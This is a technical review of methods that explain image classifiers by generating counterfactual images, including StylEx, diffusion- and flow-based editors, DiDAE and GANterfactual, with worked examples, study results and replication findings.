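Replacing a region with one from another photograph is an awkward way to show a change such as larger pupils, because the other photograph has to contain an otherwise similar eye. StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style*, instead learns a set of adjustable attributes without needing labels for them. It changes these attributes one at a time, whereas earlier generators could gradually turn a lion into a cheetah but changed all the relevant attributes together.

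StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a generator that controls each layer of the image through a list of style coordinates. Earlier research had found that one of these coordinates often controls a single visible attribute. But ordinary StyleGAN2 training doesn't involve the classifier, so the coordinates may miss a small detail that the classifier relies on. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in the training.

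An encoder E first turns a photograph x into a list of numbers (512 in the released model). StylEx appends the classifier's output C(x) to this list, and linear functions convert the result into style coordinates. The generator G uses these coordinates to reconstruct the photograph as x' = G[E(x), C(x)]. The encoder and generator learn together with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The classifier does not change during this training.

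The training minimises a sum of four losses:

loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

The adversarial loss, L_adv, is high when the discriminator classifies the generated image as fake, so it trains the generator to produce realistic images. L_reg comes from StyleGAN2 and encourages steps of equal size in the latent space to change the image by similar amounts.

The reconstruction loss, L_rec, keeps the generated image close to the photograph, so that an edit to a particular cat starts from a picture of that cat. It has three parts: the sum of the absolute differences between pixels; LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference that compares the two images through the features of a trained network; and the difference between E(x') and E(x), the coordinates the encoder gives the reconstruction and the original.

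The classifier loss, L_cls, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between C(x') and C(x), a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the classifier gives the original a 0.9 probability of "cat", the loss is 0.51 when the reconstruction gets 0.5 and 0.002 when it gets 0.88. A reconstructed retinal image that looks perfect but lacks a tiny sign of disease would have a high L_cls even though its other losses were low.

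### AttFind

Training produces many style coordinates, most of which may have little to do with the classifier. A procedure called AttFind searches for the relevant ones. To find attributes that favour "dog", it starts with a set of images that the classifier does not label "dog".

1. For every image, change each style coordinate by a fixed amount, once up and once down, and record how much the logit for "dog" changes.
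2. Average these changes over the images, separately for each coordinate and direction.
3. Discard any coordinate that raises the average logit in both directions.
4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
5. Remove the images on which that change raised the logit by more than a threshold t, since the attribute already explains them.
6. Repeat with the remaining images and coordinates until no images are left or the list has reached its chosen length.

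The third step rules out attributes that would be hard to describe in a sentence. For example, if both larger and smaller pupils made "dog" more likely on average, an explanation could not link "dog" to a change in one direction.

Removing images in the fifth step affects which attributes are listed. In this invented example with four cats, the numbers are increases in the logit for "dog", and t is 1.

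| Change | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pupils | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.025 |
| Open mouth | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Dropped ears | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.725 |

AttFind selects the pupils first and removes cats 1 and 2. On the other two cats, the average effect is 0.25 for an open mouth and 1.4 for dropped ears, so AttFind selects the ears next, although the mouth had the larger average effect over all four cats. The procedure thus favours attributes that explain images the list doesn't yet cover. This tends to make the list more varied, but the procedure doesn't check whether two coordinates look different to a person.

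### Choosing attributes for one image

StylEx has two ways of selecting attributes to explain a classifier's decision about a single photograph. One of them, independent selection, separately changes each attribute that AttFind found and shows the few with the largest effects on that image. The team used it to explain why a classifier of perceived age had labelled one person as it did. The five attributes it chose were not those with the largest average effect over many images. A viewer can compare the original portrait with five edited ones, each with a single change.

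Subset selection searches for attributes that together flip the output. It starts with the most influential attribute, then keeps adding the one with the largest further effect, given those already changed, until the class changes. The team used it to find the three changes that together made the classifier label the sick leaf "healthy". Adding attributes one at a time avoids testing every subset.

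This search can miss changes that work only together, like the two segments of the chest X-ray, because neither change helps on its own and so neither is favored as the first pick. The search may then return more changes than are needed to flip the decision, or fail to flip it. Independent selection would overlook the pair entirely.

### What people could see and name

In 2021, the team tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Each participant watched four short animations, each showing an attribute of an image changing. The two on the left showed the same attribute, and the participant had to decide which of the two on the right showed it as well. Guessing would be right half the time. A correct answer suggests that the attribute looks the same in different images and differs from the alternative, so the task tests coherence and distinctness together.

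The team also measured how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the classifier's output on 1,000 random images, then repeated the test with a generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Correct identifications | Flip rate | Flip rate without the classifier in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Cats or dogs | 93.3% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
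| Wild cat species | not tested | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.6% | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Retinal disease | not tested | 100% | 0% |

Including the classifier in the generator's training made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinas. Age and gender affect large parts of a portrait, so a generator learns to reproduce them even without the classifier. Signs of retinal disease are small, and the generator trained without the classifier produced only retinas that the classifier labelled healthy, so editing those images could not show what it classifies as disease.

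For the classifier of cats and dogs, changing ten attributes flipped the decision on only a quarter of the images, and flipping 94% took 40 attributes. The team attributes this to the large visual difference between the two classes. But a list of 40 changes is hardly easier to take in than a photograph of a dog, and a full answer to "why not 'dog'?" would usually be much longer than the statement about larger pupils.

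The results on leaf images show that people can recognise an attribute that has little effect on the classifier's decision. The team compared StylEx with an earlier method by Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, which selects the style coordinates that differ most between labelled classes. On leaves, people identified that method's attributes correctly 91% of the time, about as often as they did StylEx's. But changing up to ten of them flipped the classifier's decision for only 14.6% of the images.

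In a second study, different participants watched four animations of one attribute and described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the top attribute of the age classifier, everyone used "glasses". Every description shared a word for all but one of the StylEx attributes, but for fewer than half of those from the earlier method. Only two StylEx attributes had the same most common word.

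The naming study covered only faces, cats and dogs, because the team wanted subjects that everyone knew. For the other classifiers, the *Explaining in Style* project page gives names such as "exudates" and "cotton wool" for signs of retinal disease, and "rotten apex" for leaves. An eye doctor can use the term "exudates" (deposits leaked from blood vessels), but most people would see only yellowish spots. How easy a difference is to explain therefore depends on the audience, so a naming test should recruit the people who will receive the explanations.

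### Attempts to repeat the results

Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt StylEx in different software. The original team had released only one trained model, for perceived age, and could not share its training code. Using that model's weights, the rebuilt version gave the same four leading attributes: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour.

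They also repeated both studies, with 30 people in each. Participants identified attributes correctly 94% of the time for perceived gender and 97.8% for perceived age, close to the original figures. However, the images for perceived age came from the original team's supplementary material, so that result confirms what people see in those images but is little evidence of whether a newly trained model would do as well.

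People agreed less on what to call a change than in the original study. The most common word appeared in 93% of descriptions for a moustache, 90% for glasses and 73% for a cat's or dog's mouth, but in only 37% for a change in skin brightness and 30% for a change to the teeth. Van de Geijn and colleagues mention only skin colour as an exception to majority agreement, though their figures show that teeth are another. For one portrait, two of the five leading attributes were "white hair" and "shiny white hair", which suggests that attributes on the same list can be hard to tell apart.

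The replication left the main technical claim untested. According to the original team, training StylEx took about a week on eight graphics processors, and every new classifier needs its own generator. Van de Geijn and colleagues tried a small version on handwritten 8s and 9s, but the training was unstable and sometimes got stuck. The run that converged used a classifier that always output "8", so the training was in effect done without a classifier.

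A separate replication, also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained new models on three sets of low-resolution images. The 54 people in its study could identify the attributes "to a certain degree". Its results support the original claims, although the images were too poor to compare the figures directly. The generated images also became less realistic as more attributes were changed, which is another reason to change only a few.

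### Stating the difference in words

StylEx finds a change first and leaves people to name it, while other methods start with words. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) builds a counterfactual image from instructions such as "remove the car". It needs a list of the objects in each image. It finds the image of the other class whose objects are most similar, then chooses the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other with the smallest total change. The size of a substitution is the distance between the two words in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, so replacing a car with a truck counts as a smaller change than replacing it with a tree.

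An image-editing model then makes the edits one at a time, and the method runs the classifier after each one until the output changes. For one photograph of a street, the classifier's output was "stop", and to a human eye the reason was a car blocking the way. Removing the car was enough to change the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024 that accepts images. The output of DenseNet, a conventional image classifier, changed only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building.

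For the driving scenes in a small survey, DenseNet changed its output after an average of 5.2 edits, while people thought the label should have changed after 2.2. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 2.2 and 1.3. Spanos and colleagues take this as a sign that conventional classifiers don't divide scenes into objects as people do. They may be right, but repeated editing also damages the images. People judged only about 60% of the images for DenseNet to be free of visible faults, so those faults may have caused some of its changes in output. An explanation like "without the car, the pavement and the building" would then be easy to understand but wrong about the cause.

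Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid damaged pictures by not producing any. They explain classifiers that decide whether a photograph is private or public. These classifiers work from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the photograph in a space that also contains phrases. A model that accepts images writes a description of the photograph, and a language model reduces the description to tags such as "woman" and "licence". The method then forms every combination of up to three tags and subtracts each from the photograph's embedding:

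x' = x − e,

where e is the direction from a neutral phrase, such as "a photo of object", to a phrase that contains the tags. If the classifier's output for x' is "public", the tags become a candidate explanation. For a photograph of a driving licence, one result is that the output would have been "public" without the licence, the woman and the issuing agency.

The method gives the user up to three explanations, chosen from those that offer the best compromises between confidence in the new output and closeness to the original. Baia and Cavallaro measure closeness separately from the number of tags, because one large change can move an embedding far from the original while many tiny ones can leave it close.

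For 99% of the private photographs in one collection and 92% in another, the new method found at least one combination of tags that flipped the classifier's output. CounTEX, an earlier method with a fixed list of concepts, flipped the output for all of these photographs, but often changed more than 50 concepts to do so. About three quarters of the tags in the new method's explanations matched something that a separate program detected in the photograph. For CounTEX, the figure was between 12% and 35%, even counting only its leading concepts.

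These explanations are short by design, but subtracting a phrase may not remove only what the phrase describes. When Baia and Cavallaro subtracted "baby" from one photograph, its similarity to "one year old" also fell. Random changes to an embedding can also flip the output. With 200 attempts per photograph, they did so for 22% of the photographs in one collection and 46% in the other. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.7 in the new output reduced these figures to 3% and 26%. The method therefore filters out low-confidence flips, though in the second collection the filter would still let quite a few meaningless ones through.

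Missing words are another problem. One photograph showed six people talking around a table. The description mentioned them, but none of the seven tags did, so none of the 63 combinations of up to three tags could show whether the classifier was responding to the people. The method also produces no changed image in which a user could notice what the words left out.

A sentence also covers many possible images, and the classifier may not give them all the same output. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) examines, for example, whether a classifier would still label a person "young" if they had glasses or grey hair. It generates several portraits that fit the same condition and gives the probability that the condition is sufficient to change the output. In one changed portrait, the person was supposed to be no longer young, but the classifier still labeled them "young".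 A single successful portrait would not have shown such exceptions, so a probability suits a claim in words better than one example.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* links words and images more closely by building named concepts into the generator. A user switches a concept on or off, and the generator changes the relevant parts of the picture. On celebrity portraits, this method flipped the classifier's output at least as often as earlier methods and kept the edited image closer to the original.

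All of these methods depend on having the right vocabulary. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and Jones, 2026) describes the usual choice as one between concepts that match the classifier's behaviour but have no names, and named concepts that require changing or retraining the classifier. In the paper's alternative, a language model generates candidate words for each class, and a second model marks where each word applies in the images. The method then keeps the concepts that help to reconstruct the classifier's internal values. Inserting or deleting these concepts affected the classifier's decisions. But if a classifier of leaves relies on the dark table underneath them, and the language model lists only parts and diseases of leaves, the explanation will have no word for the table.

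## Producing the changed image with diffusion and flow models

A generator can show a change that a list of words leaves out, such as a different table under a leaf. StylEx trains a new generator for every classifier. Most later methods instead reuse a diffusion model trained on a large collection of images without a classifier. They then use the classifier when editing a particular photograph.

### From noise to an image

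A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a clean image x is mixed with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε.

As the step t rises from 1 to T, a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so x_1 is almost the clean image and x_T almost pure noise. A network receives x_t and t and learns to estimate ε. Rearranging the formula turns that into an estimate of the clean image:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · estimated noise) / √a_t.

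Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, a_t is 0.64 and the noise is 0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94. If the network estimates the noise as 0.4, the estimated clean value is (0.94 − 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.875. Under heavy noise, many different clean images could have produced the same noisy image, so the estimate tends towards their average, which looks blurred.

To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise. At each step it estimates the noise, removes some of it and usually adds a little fresh noise. Large shapes form in the early steps and fine details in the later ones.

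### Steering with the classifier

In 2022, Augustin and colleagues used this process to explain classifiers of ImageNet photographs. Their diffusion model knew nothing of the classes, so the features of the target class had to come from a classifier. Each backward step draws the next image from a normal distribution around a mean μ. The method shifts that mean:

new mean = μ + Σ ∇[C_c log p(y' | x̂) − C_d ‖x − x̂‖₁].

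Here Σ is the variance of the step, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the noisy image. The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the target output. The second is the summed absolute distance from the original image, and C_c and C_d are weights. This resembles Wachter and colleagues' penalty, except that μ also moves the image towards realistic pictures.

An earlier method of this kind needed different weights for different images, which made them hard to set. Augustin and colleagues therefore divide each gradient by its length and scale the result to the size of μ. The same weights, 0.1 for the classifier and 0.15 for the distance, then worked across images and classifiers. To explain an ordinary classifier, the method also needs the robust classifier described earlier.

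Shifting the mean approximates the steered process well only if the steering terms have low curvature, which is hard to verify.

In a test, 20 people found the changes meaningful in 62% of the new method's images and 39% of the earlier method's. But they found only 35% of the new method's images realistic, compared with 52% of the earlier method's. They judged realism regardless of whether the image showed the target class, so realistic images of the wrong class counted towards the earlier method's score.

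### How much noise to add

These methods usually add some noise to the original photograph and then remove it step by step, because starting from pure noise would discard the photograph. More noise allows larger shapes to change, and less noise preserves more of the picture. Augustin and colleagues start at step 100 of 200.

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, argue that in any method that steps down through the noise levels, early edits are hard to confine to one place and late ones may be too weak to change the class. Their method mixes the original with noise once and stays at that noise level. It predicts a clean image, uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the noisy image, and repeats this up to 15 times, stopping when the target output reaches a probability of 0.85.

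On portraits where the target was to add or remove a smile, a mixture with 20% noise flipped 87% of decisions and changed an average of 3.2 other attributes. Mixtures with 40%, 60% and 80% noise all flipped 99.9%, but the average number of other attributes that changed rose from 1.2 at 40% noise to 2.2 at 80%. Adding less noise therefore doesn't reliably lead to a smaller change. In a simpler version without masks, 15 updates at a fixed noise level flipped 95% of decisions, compared with 90% when the noise level fell between updates.

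### Filtering the gradient through the denoiser

Ordinary classifiers are trained on clean images, so their gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. Most methods therefore run the classifier on a denoised image and backpropagate the gradient through the denoiser.

Denoising the image before classifying it also filters the gradient. Suppose an image has two pixels, which are always equal in realistic images, and the denoiser replaces both with their average. The classifier's score is 10(x₁ − x₂) + x₁ + x₂. Its gradient is (11, −9), so the fastest way to raise the score is to brighten the first pixel and darken the second, which makes the image unrealistic. After denoising, the difference between the pixels is always zero, so the score becomes z₁ + z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the noisy pixels. The gradient with respect to them is (1, 1), so the search can only brighten or darken both pixels together.

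The amount of computation depends on how thoroughly the method denoises the image. DiME, an early method, denoises it completely at every step. With 100 steps, that could take 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 runs of the denoiser. A successor, FastDiME, uses the one-step estimate x̂ and would need about 100 runs. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) puts the actual speed-up at about 20 times. However, errors in the estimate can make the gradient unstable. FiRe avoids these errors with a network that produces a good clean image in one pass, but training that network took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours per dataset on four graphics processors.

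A fourth method, ACE, starts with an adversarial attack and uses the diffusion model to filter it. The filtering can turn an otherwise invisible pattern into a visible change.

### Leaving the rest of the picture alone

Generators tend to make small changes across the whole image. After its search, ACE restores the original pixels in regions that don't need to change. Restoring pixels this late can spoil other properties of the image, and may even undo the change in the classifier's decision.

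FiRe restores the original image at every update. It finds the pixels to which the target logit is most sensitive, such as the top 5% for a smile, and keeps the largest connected patch. One mask accumulates all the patches found, so that no edit is left half-finished. A second mask, with soft edges, covers only the current patch and determines which changes appear in the picture.

In both methods, the classifier determines which region is edited. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues let the user choose the region beforehand. They show a photograph of a jay that an earlier method changed until the classifier output "bulbul". The edit altered the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so a viewer could read almost any explanation into it.

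If R is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside, the counterfactual image must satisfy

f(x') = y' and (1 − R) ∘ x' = (1 − R) ∘ x,

where ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. The task is now to fill a hole in the picture, with the classifier's gradient steering what goes into it. The region can come from a heat map, a program that outlines a named object, or a brush. For the heat map, the team adds up Integrated Gradients scores within small squares and takes the highest-scoring ones, because single pixels would give a scattered region. Using the brush, they found that changing either the paws or the snout of a cat was enough for the output "tiger".

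Sobieski and colleagues argue that these edits support causal conclusions about the classifier. This is right for a single image, because everything outside the region is identical, so the new pixels must have caused the flip. But the flip is weak evidence that the region was especially important. When the team paired photographs with random patches covering 10% to 20% of the image, they still flipped 88% to 97% of decisions, depending on the classes. If almost any patch can flip the decision, a flip produced by a new head shows only that the new head was sufficient. The beak's colour and shape might also have changed together, in which case the flip doesn't show which change mattered. And no region can isolate a property of the whole picture, such as a colour cast.

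### Reflecting the image in the decision boundary

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object in *Looking in the Mirror* that most generators work in their own space, which may have little to do with how the classifier separates the classes. Their method, Mirror-CFE, works in the classifier's feature space, where each image is represented by the list of numbers z that the network computes just before its last layer. Because the last layer is linear, the boundary between two classes is flat in this space, but extremely complicated in pixel space.

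Let w be the target class's weights minus the original class's, and b the corresponding difference in the constant terms. The method moves z straight towards the boundary and through it:

z_k = z − 2k (w·z + b) w / ‖w‖².

The formula printed in the paper omits one division by ‖w‖, which makes no difference if w has length 1. At k = 0.5 the point lies on the boundary, and at k = 1 it is the mirror image of z, with the probabilities of the two classes swapped. In the earlier example with the score 3a + b − 5, the point (1, 1) moves to (1.3, 1.1) and then to (1.6, 1.2), and the score rises from −1 to 0 to 1. The move to the boundary is the DeepFool attack, applied to features instead of pixels.

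A decoder then turns z_k into a picture, and this step can reintroduce invisible changes. When the team trained the decoder to keep the picture close to the original, it learned to add imperceptible noise. They instead required it to preserve the ratio between z_k's distances to a real example of the target class and to the original. If z_k is twice as far from the example as from the original, the generated picture should also be twice as far from the example as from the original in pixels, give or take 20%.

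This helped only in part. For handwritten digits, the first picture past the boundary showed small, sensible edits, such as a rubbed-out line. For two of three clothing examples and one blood-cell example, that first picture was still adversarial, and visible changes appeared only as k approached 1. So the shortest path in feature space doesn't guarantee an intelligible picture either. The method's main advantage is that it produces a sequence of pictures showing what changes first and what changes later. It needs access to the classifier's internal features and a new decoder for each classifier.

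### The smooth counterfactual explorer

The methods so far leave two problems from earlier sections largely unsolved. A realistic image can change the decision through a quirk of the classifier, and a single explanation can leave out others. Bender and colleagues designed the smooth counterfactual explorer to address both. For an original image x, it works as follows.

1. Train a smooth copy of the classifier. The copy learns to match the original's outputs on altered training images, including adversarial ones and blends of two pictures. It also uses smoother arithmetic between its layers.
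2. Start from x, add noise and run the diffusion model's denoiser.
3. Compute the copy's gradient through the denoiser and take a small step away from the current class.
4. Apply the lock, which cancels any movement that repeats an earlier counterfactual, both in latent space and in pixels.
5. Restore the original pixels wherever the change is unnecessary.
6. Run the original classifier. If its output has not changed enough, return to step 2.
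7. Save the image and start again from x to find the next one.

At the end, the method groups similar changes from the whole dataset and ranks the groups by the size of their average change.

The earlier smile example, with its threshold at 0.5 and its quirk between 0.30 and 0.31, shows how the copy helps. Suppose the copy outputs the average of the classifier's output over a window 0.1 wide. At 0.305 the quirk fills only a tenth of the window, so the average is 0.1, while at 0.5 it is 0.5. The copy's gradient would therefore lead the search towards a real smile. However, step 6 uses the original classifier, so the search could still stop early if a step happened to land on the quirk.

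The team illustrates the lock with an imaginary classifier that responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removed the bow tie, the second cannot remove it again. The second could remove the hat or change the background, but it removes only the hat because step 5 favours small edits. Earlier methods could vary their counterfactuals only by repeating the search with different random noise, which might remove the bow tie every time.

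Finding K counterfactuals with T steps each takes up to K × T passes forwards and backwards through the diffusion model, plus as many forward passes for the restoration. K is usually 1 or 2, since few photographs have more than two distinct explanations. The lock and the restoration work best when attributes occupy separate parts of the image, as a hat and a bow tie do. They work less well for a person's apparent age and gender, which affect the same parts of the face.

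### Learning a flow between classes

A flow model also carries one set of images to another, but along smooth paths. It learns a velocity v(x, t) for every point x and time t, and moves an image by following

dx/dt = v(x, t)

from t = 0 to t = 1. Training needs only pairs of images. For a pair x₀ and x₁, one picks a random point on the straight line between them, (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, and trains the network to output the velocity x₁ − x₀ there. Once someone has trained the flow, nobody has to search for each counterfactual with the classifier's gradient.

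*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a flow from random noise to the latent space of an existing generator. The flow also receives the class that the classifier assigned to each image. Running it backwards with the current class ("lifting") removes the information about that class and leaves the rest, such as the slant of someone's handwriting. Running it forwards with the target class ("landing") adds information about the new class. Doing both steps in full would discard too much of the original image, so the method makes many small leaps and checks the class after each.

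This requires only the classifier's labels, so a group of people could act as the classifier. To simulate that, the team used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label faces as smiling or not. After five leaps, 71% of the faces had the target label, and after 20 leaps, 99% did.

In an optional last stage, the landing step is slightly longer than the lifting step, which strengthens the features of the target class. Cao and colleagues call the resulting counterfactuals reliable because they cross both the classifier's boundary between the classes and the true one. When the team added a weak galaxy classifier's ordinary counterfactuals to its training data, its accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.7%. Adding the strengthened ones instead raised it to 82.4%. The strengthened images are therefore probably better pictures of the target class, but the ordinary ones seem preferable for explaining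 the weak classifier, because they show where its own boundary lies, including where that boundary is wrong.

CounterFlow, from Sevellec and colleagues, turns an image of one class into an image of another without passing through noise. In training, it pairs each image with the most similar image of the target class, as measured in another network's latent space. A second loss favours velocities that lead to the target output. CounterFlow produces a counterfactual by following the flow in 40 steps. On small colour photographs, FastDiME required about 900 times as much computation per image as CounterFlow.

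So far the team has tested CounterFlow only on handwritten digits and on photographs 32 pixels wide. In most of their examples, the output flips early in the path, and the remaining steps make the picture a more convincing member of the new class. Once a frog has fully turned into a ship, it is hard to see which part of the change flipped the output. The first picture after the flip might be a better explanation, even if it is less attractive.

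### One edit in a frozen vision model

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, replace the search with a single calculation. Their method, DiDAE, uses a large vision model such as CLIP, whose weights stay frozen. The model turns a photograph into a representation z. A dictionary supplies directions v_k in the space of these representations, ideally one for each visible property, and c_k measures how much of direction k the photograph contains. The edit is

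z' = z + δ_k v_k, with δ_k = c'_k − c_k,

where c'_k is the new amount. A diffusion model then decodes z' into a picture. To preserve this particular photograph, the method first works out the noise from which the decoder would reproduce it, and reuses that noise for the edited version. The noise carries details that z doesn't determine, such as pose and layout.

The directions can come from labelled attributes, from the main ways the representations vary, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each representation down into a few of many possible components. DiDAE sets the size of the edit by moving c_k to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images. This keeps each coefficient within a realistic range, though the combination of coefficients may still be unusual.

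To choose between the highest and lowest value of c_k, the method approximates the classifier with a linear score, P(z) = w·z + b. Suppose P is −1, c_k is 0.2 with a range from −0.5 to 0.9, and w·v_k is 2. Raising c_k to 0.9 adds 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 to the score, which becomes 0.4 and changes sign. Raising c_k by 0.5 would have reached the boundary, so the edit is larger than necessary, which makes it easier to see. The linear score may be wrong, so the flip still has to be checked on the real classifier.

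The team reports that DiDAE is up to 2,000 times as fast as the best earlier method. Their measurements, in counterfactuals per second on one graphics processor, show how much this depends on the images:

| Method | Artificial squares | Portraits | Tissue under a microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ACE | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| FastDiME | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| Smooth counterfactual explorer | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
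| DiDAE | 47.8 | 14.3 | 0.35 |

DiDAE's speed gain over the smooth counterfactual explorer is largest on the squares. It is about 700 times as fast on portraits but only 17 times as fast on tissue, where it is slightly slower than FastDiME. At these rates, 10,000 portraits would take DiDAE about 12 minutes and the smooth counterfactual explorer nearly six days. These times exclude training the decoder and the dictionary, but the same decoder and dictionary can be used with every classifier for the same kind of image.

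The dictionary is also the method's main weakness. People can't interpret an edit along a direction that has no meaning to them, and no direction can change a detail that the classifier relies on but the vision model's representation leaves out. On ImageNet photographs, the decoder also often rearranged the whole scene, so an edit meant to add railway tracks, for example, could produce a different picture.

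### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on access to the classifier. Guided diffusion, FiRe and region constraints need the classifier's gradient for every image, and Mirror-CFE also needs its internal features. Someone who can only submit images and read the outputs can use LeapFactual or DiDAE.

The type and number of images available matter almost as much. For everyday photographs, there are public diffusion models, as well as a dictionary and decoder for DiDAE. A hospital with an unusual type of scan would probably have to train its own generator, whichever method it chose. LeapFactual also needs many images labelled by the classifier being explained. The experiment with faces used 20,000.

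The smooth counterfactual explorer is a good choice for a single disputed decision, because it guards against quirks and a wait of a minute hardly matters. It is too slow for thousands of images, for which DiDAE is the obvious candidate. FiRe's speed is in between, at about 2.6 portraits per second, though this was measured on different hardware.

If the user wants several distinct explanations, the lock works well for attributes in separate parts of the image, and DiDAE's directions suit attributes that overlap, such as hair colour and apparent gender. A user who already suspects that one part of the image influenced the decision can restrict the edit to that part, then make the same kind of edit to a few random patches of the same size to see whether they change the classifier's output just as easily.

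## Checking that the change reflects the classifier

A generator learns from a collection of photographs which features tend to occur together, so it may change several of them when the classifier responds to only one. Someone who compares the two pictures may then attribute to the classifier an association that only the generator has learned.

In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, blond people are more often women and more often wear heavy makeup. In 2026, Bender and colleagues tested a diffusion autoencoder, a generator with a single editing direction per classifier, on a classifier of blond hair. One edit changed hair colour, apparent gender and makeup together. The classifier may rely on makeup, since it learned from similar portraits, but the original and edited pictures alone can't show whether it does. Shukla reports that edits to a smile, eye colour or hair often also alter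 the clothing or background.

A generator may also be unable to draw what the classifier uses, as happened with retinal images when the StylEx team trained the generator without the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes the general problem as explaining one black box with another. A feature of the changed image may come from the classifier, the generator or the search that links them. Several checks help to tell these sources apart, and it makes sense to start with the easiest.

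### Running the classifier on the finished image

If the classifier doesn't output y' for x', the explanation is false. It is easy to skip checking this when a method uses an approximation of the classifier. DiDAE, for instance, chooses its edits with a linear approximation. Bender and colleagues tested it on a classifier they had trained to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats by relying on jets of water. Edits along a direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire" flipped the approximation 309 times, but only 4 of them also flipped the real classifier and changed the picture as intended. Edits along the water-jet direction flipped the approximation 444 times. Of these, 109 also flipped the real classifier, and 92 of those 109 changed the picture as intended.

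The check fails even more often when a method generates images without using the classifier. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) explained a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into healthy lungs and lungs with pneumonia. They started from CycleGAN, a pair of generators that translate between two kinds of image without matched examples. Generator G adds pneumonia to X-rays of healthy lungs, and generator F removes it from X-rays that show it. Two discriminators push the results to look like real X-rays of the target class. A further loss compares F(G(x)) with x, so a round trip should return the original X-ray, and another discourages changes to an X-ray that already belongs to the target class.

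This training teaches the generators how two labelled piles of X-rays differ, which may not be how the classifier tells them apart. Mertes and colleagues therefore added a loss that involves the classifier:

L_counter = ‖C(G(x_h)) − (0, 1)‖² + ‖C(F(x_p)) − (1, 0)‖²,

averaged over the training images. C gives the probabilities of "healthy" and "pneumonia", x_h is a healthy X-ray and x_p is one with pneumonia. If the classifier gives G's altered X-ray probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the first term is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. With 0.1 and 0.9, it is only 0.02.

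| Test images | Flip rate with the classifier in the loss | Flip rate of the plain CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy lungs | 99.77% | 34.58% |
| Pneumonia | 87.19% | 42.43% |
| All | 94.68% | 37.75% |

The classifier labeled 91.7% of real test X-rays correctly, so accurate translations should have flipped most of its decisions. The plain CycleGAN's images evidently lacked much of what the classifier relies on, and a viewer judging only their realism could easily have missed this.

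A high flip rate is weak evidence of a good explanation, because G can satisfy the new loss with any pattern the classifier accepts. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* reports a retest of the method on brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. The method flipped the classifier's decision for most of the brain scans, but the changed images resembled each other far more than the originals did, and they were far from their own originals. The generator seems to have learned to draw nearly the same picture whatever the input. The small datasets may partly explain this, since there were only 1,250 skin images, whereas Mertes and colleagues had trained on 10,403 X-rays. Detecting this failure requires comparing several changed images, such as a dozen side by side, because a single pair of pictures would not reveal it.

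### Comparing with the plain reconstruction

A generator has to reproduce a photograph before it can edit it, and the reproduction usually loses some detail. Anyone who compares x' directly with x may mistake this lost detail for part of the explanation. To avoid this, one can have the generator reproduce x without editing it and run the classifier on that image too.

Suppose the pneumonia logit minus the healthy logit is 3.0 for the original X-ray, 0.5 for its reconstruction and −1.0 for the counterfactual image. Of the total drop of 4.0, the reconstruction causes 2.5 and the edit only 1.5. In a worse case, the reconstruction alone would flip the decision.

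*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) reports that passing real chest X-rays through its generator without any edit often lowered the classifier's predictions of disease. The reconstruction had apparently removed some of the features that had led to the high predictions.

Comparing pixels can't replace running the classifier, because a network can extract different features from images that look almost the same. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) presents MoPaDi, a method for microscope images of tissue. Its reconstructions of bowel tumours scored 0.967 out of 1 on a standard measure of structural similarity. When another pathology network converted the originals and reconstructions into features, the similarity between those features was only 0.837. DiDAE avoids reconstruction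 error by storing the noise that reproduces the photograph exactly, but an edit can still change too much.

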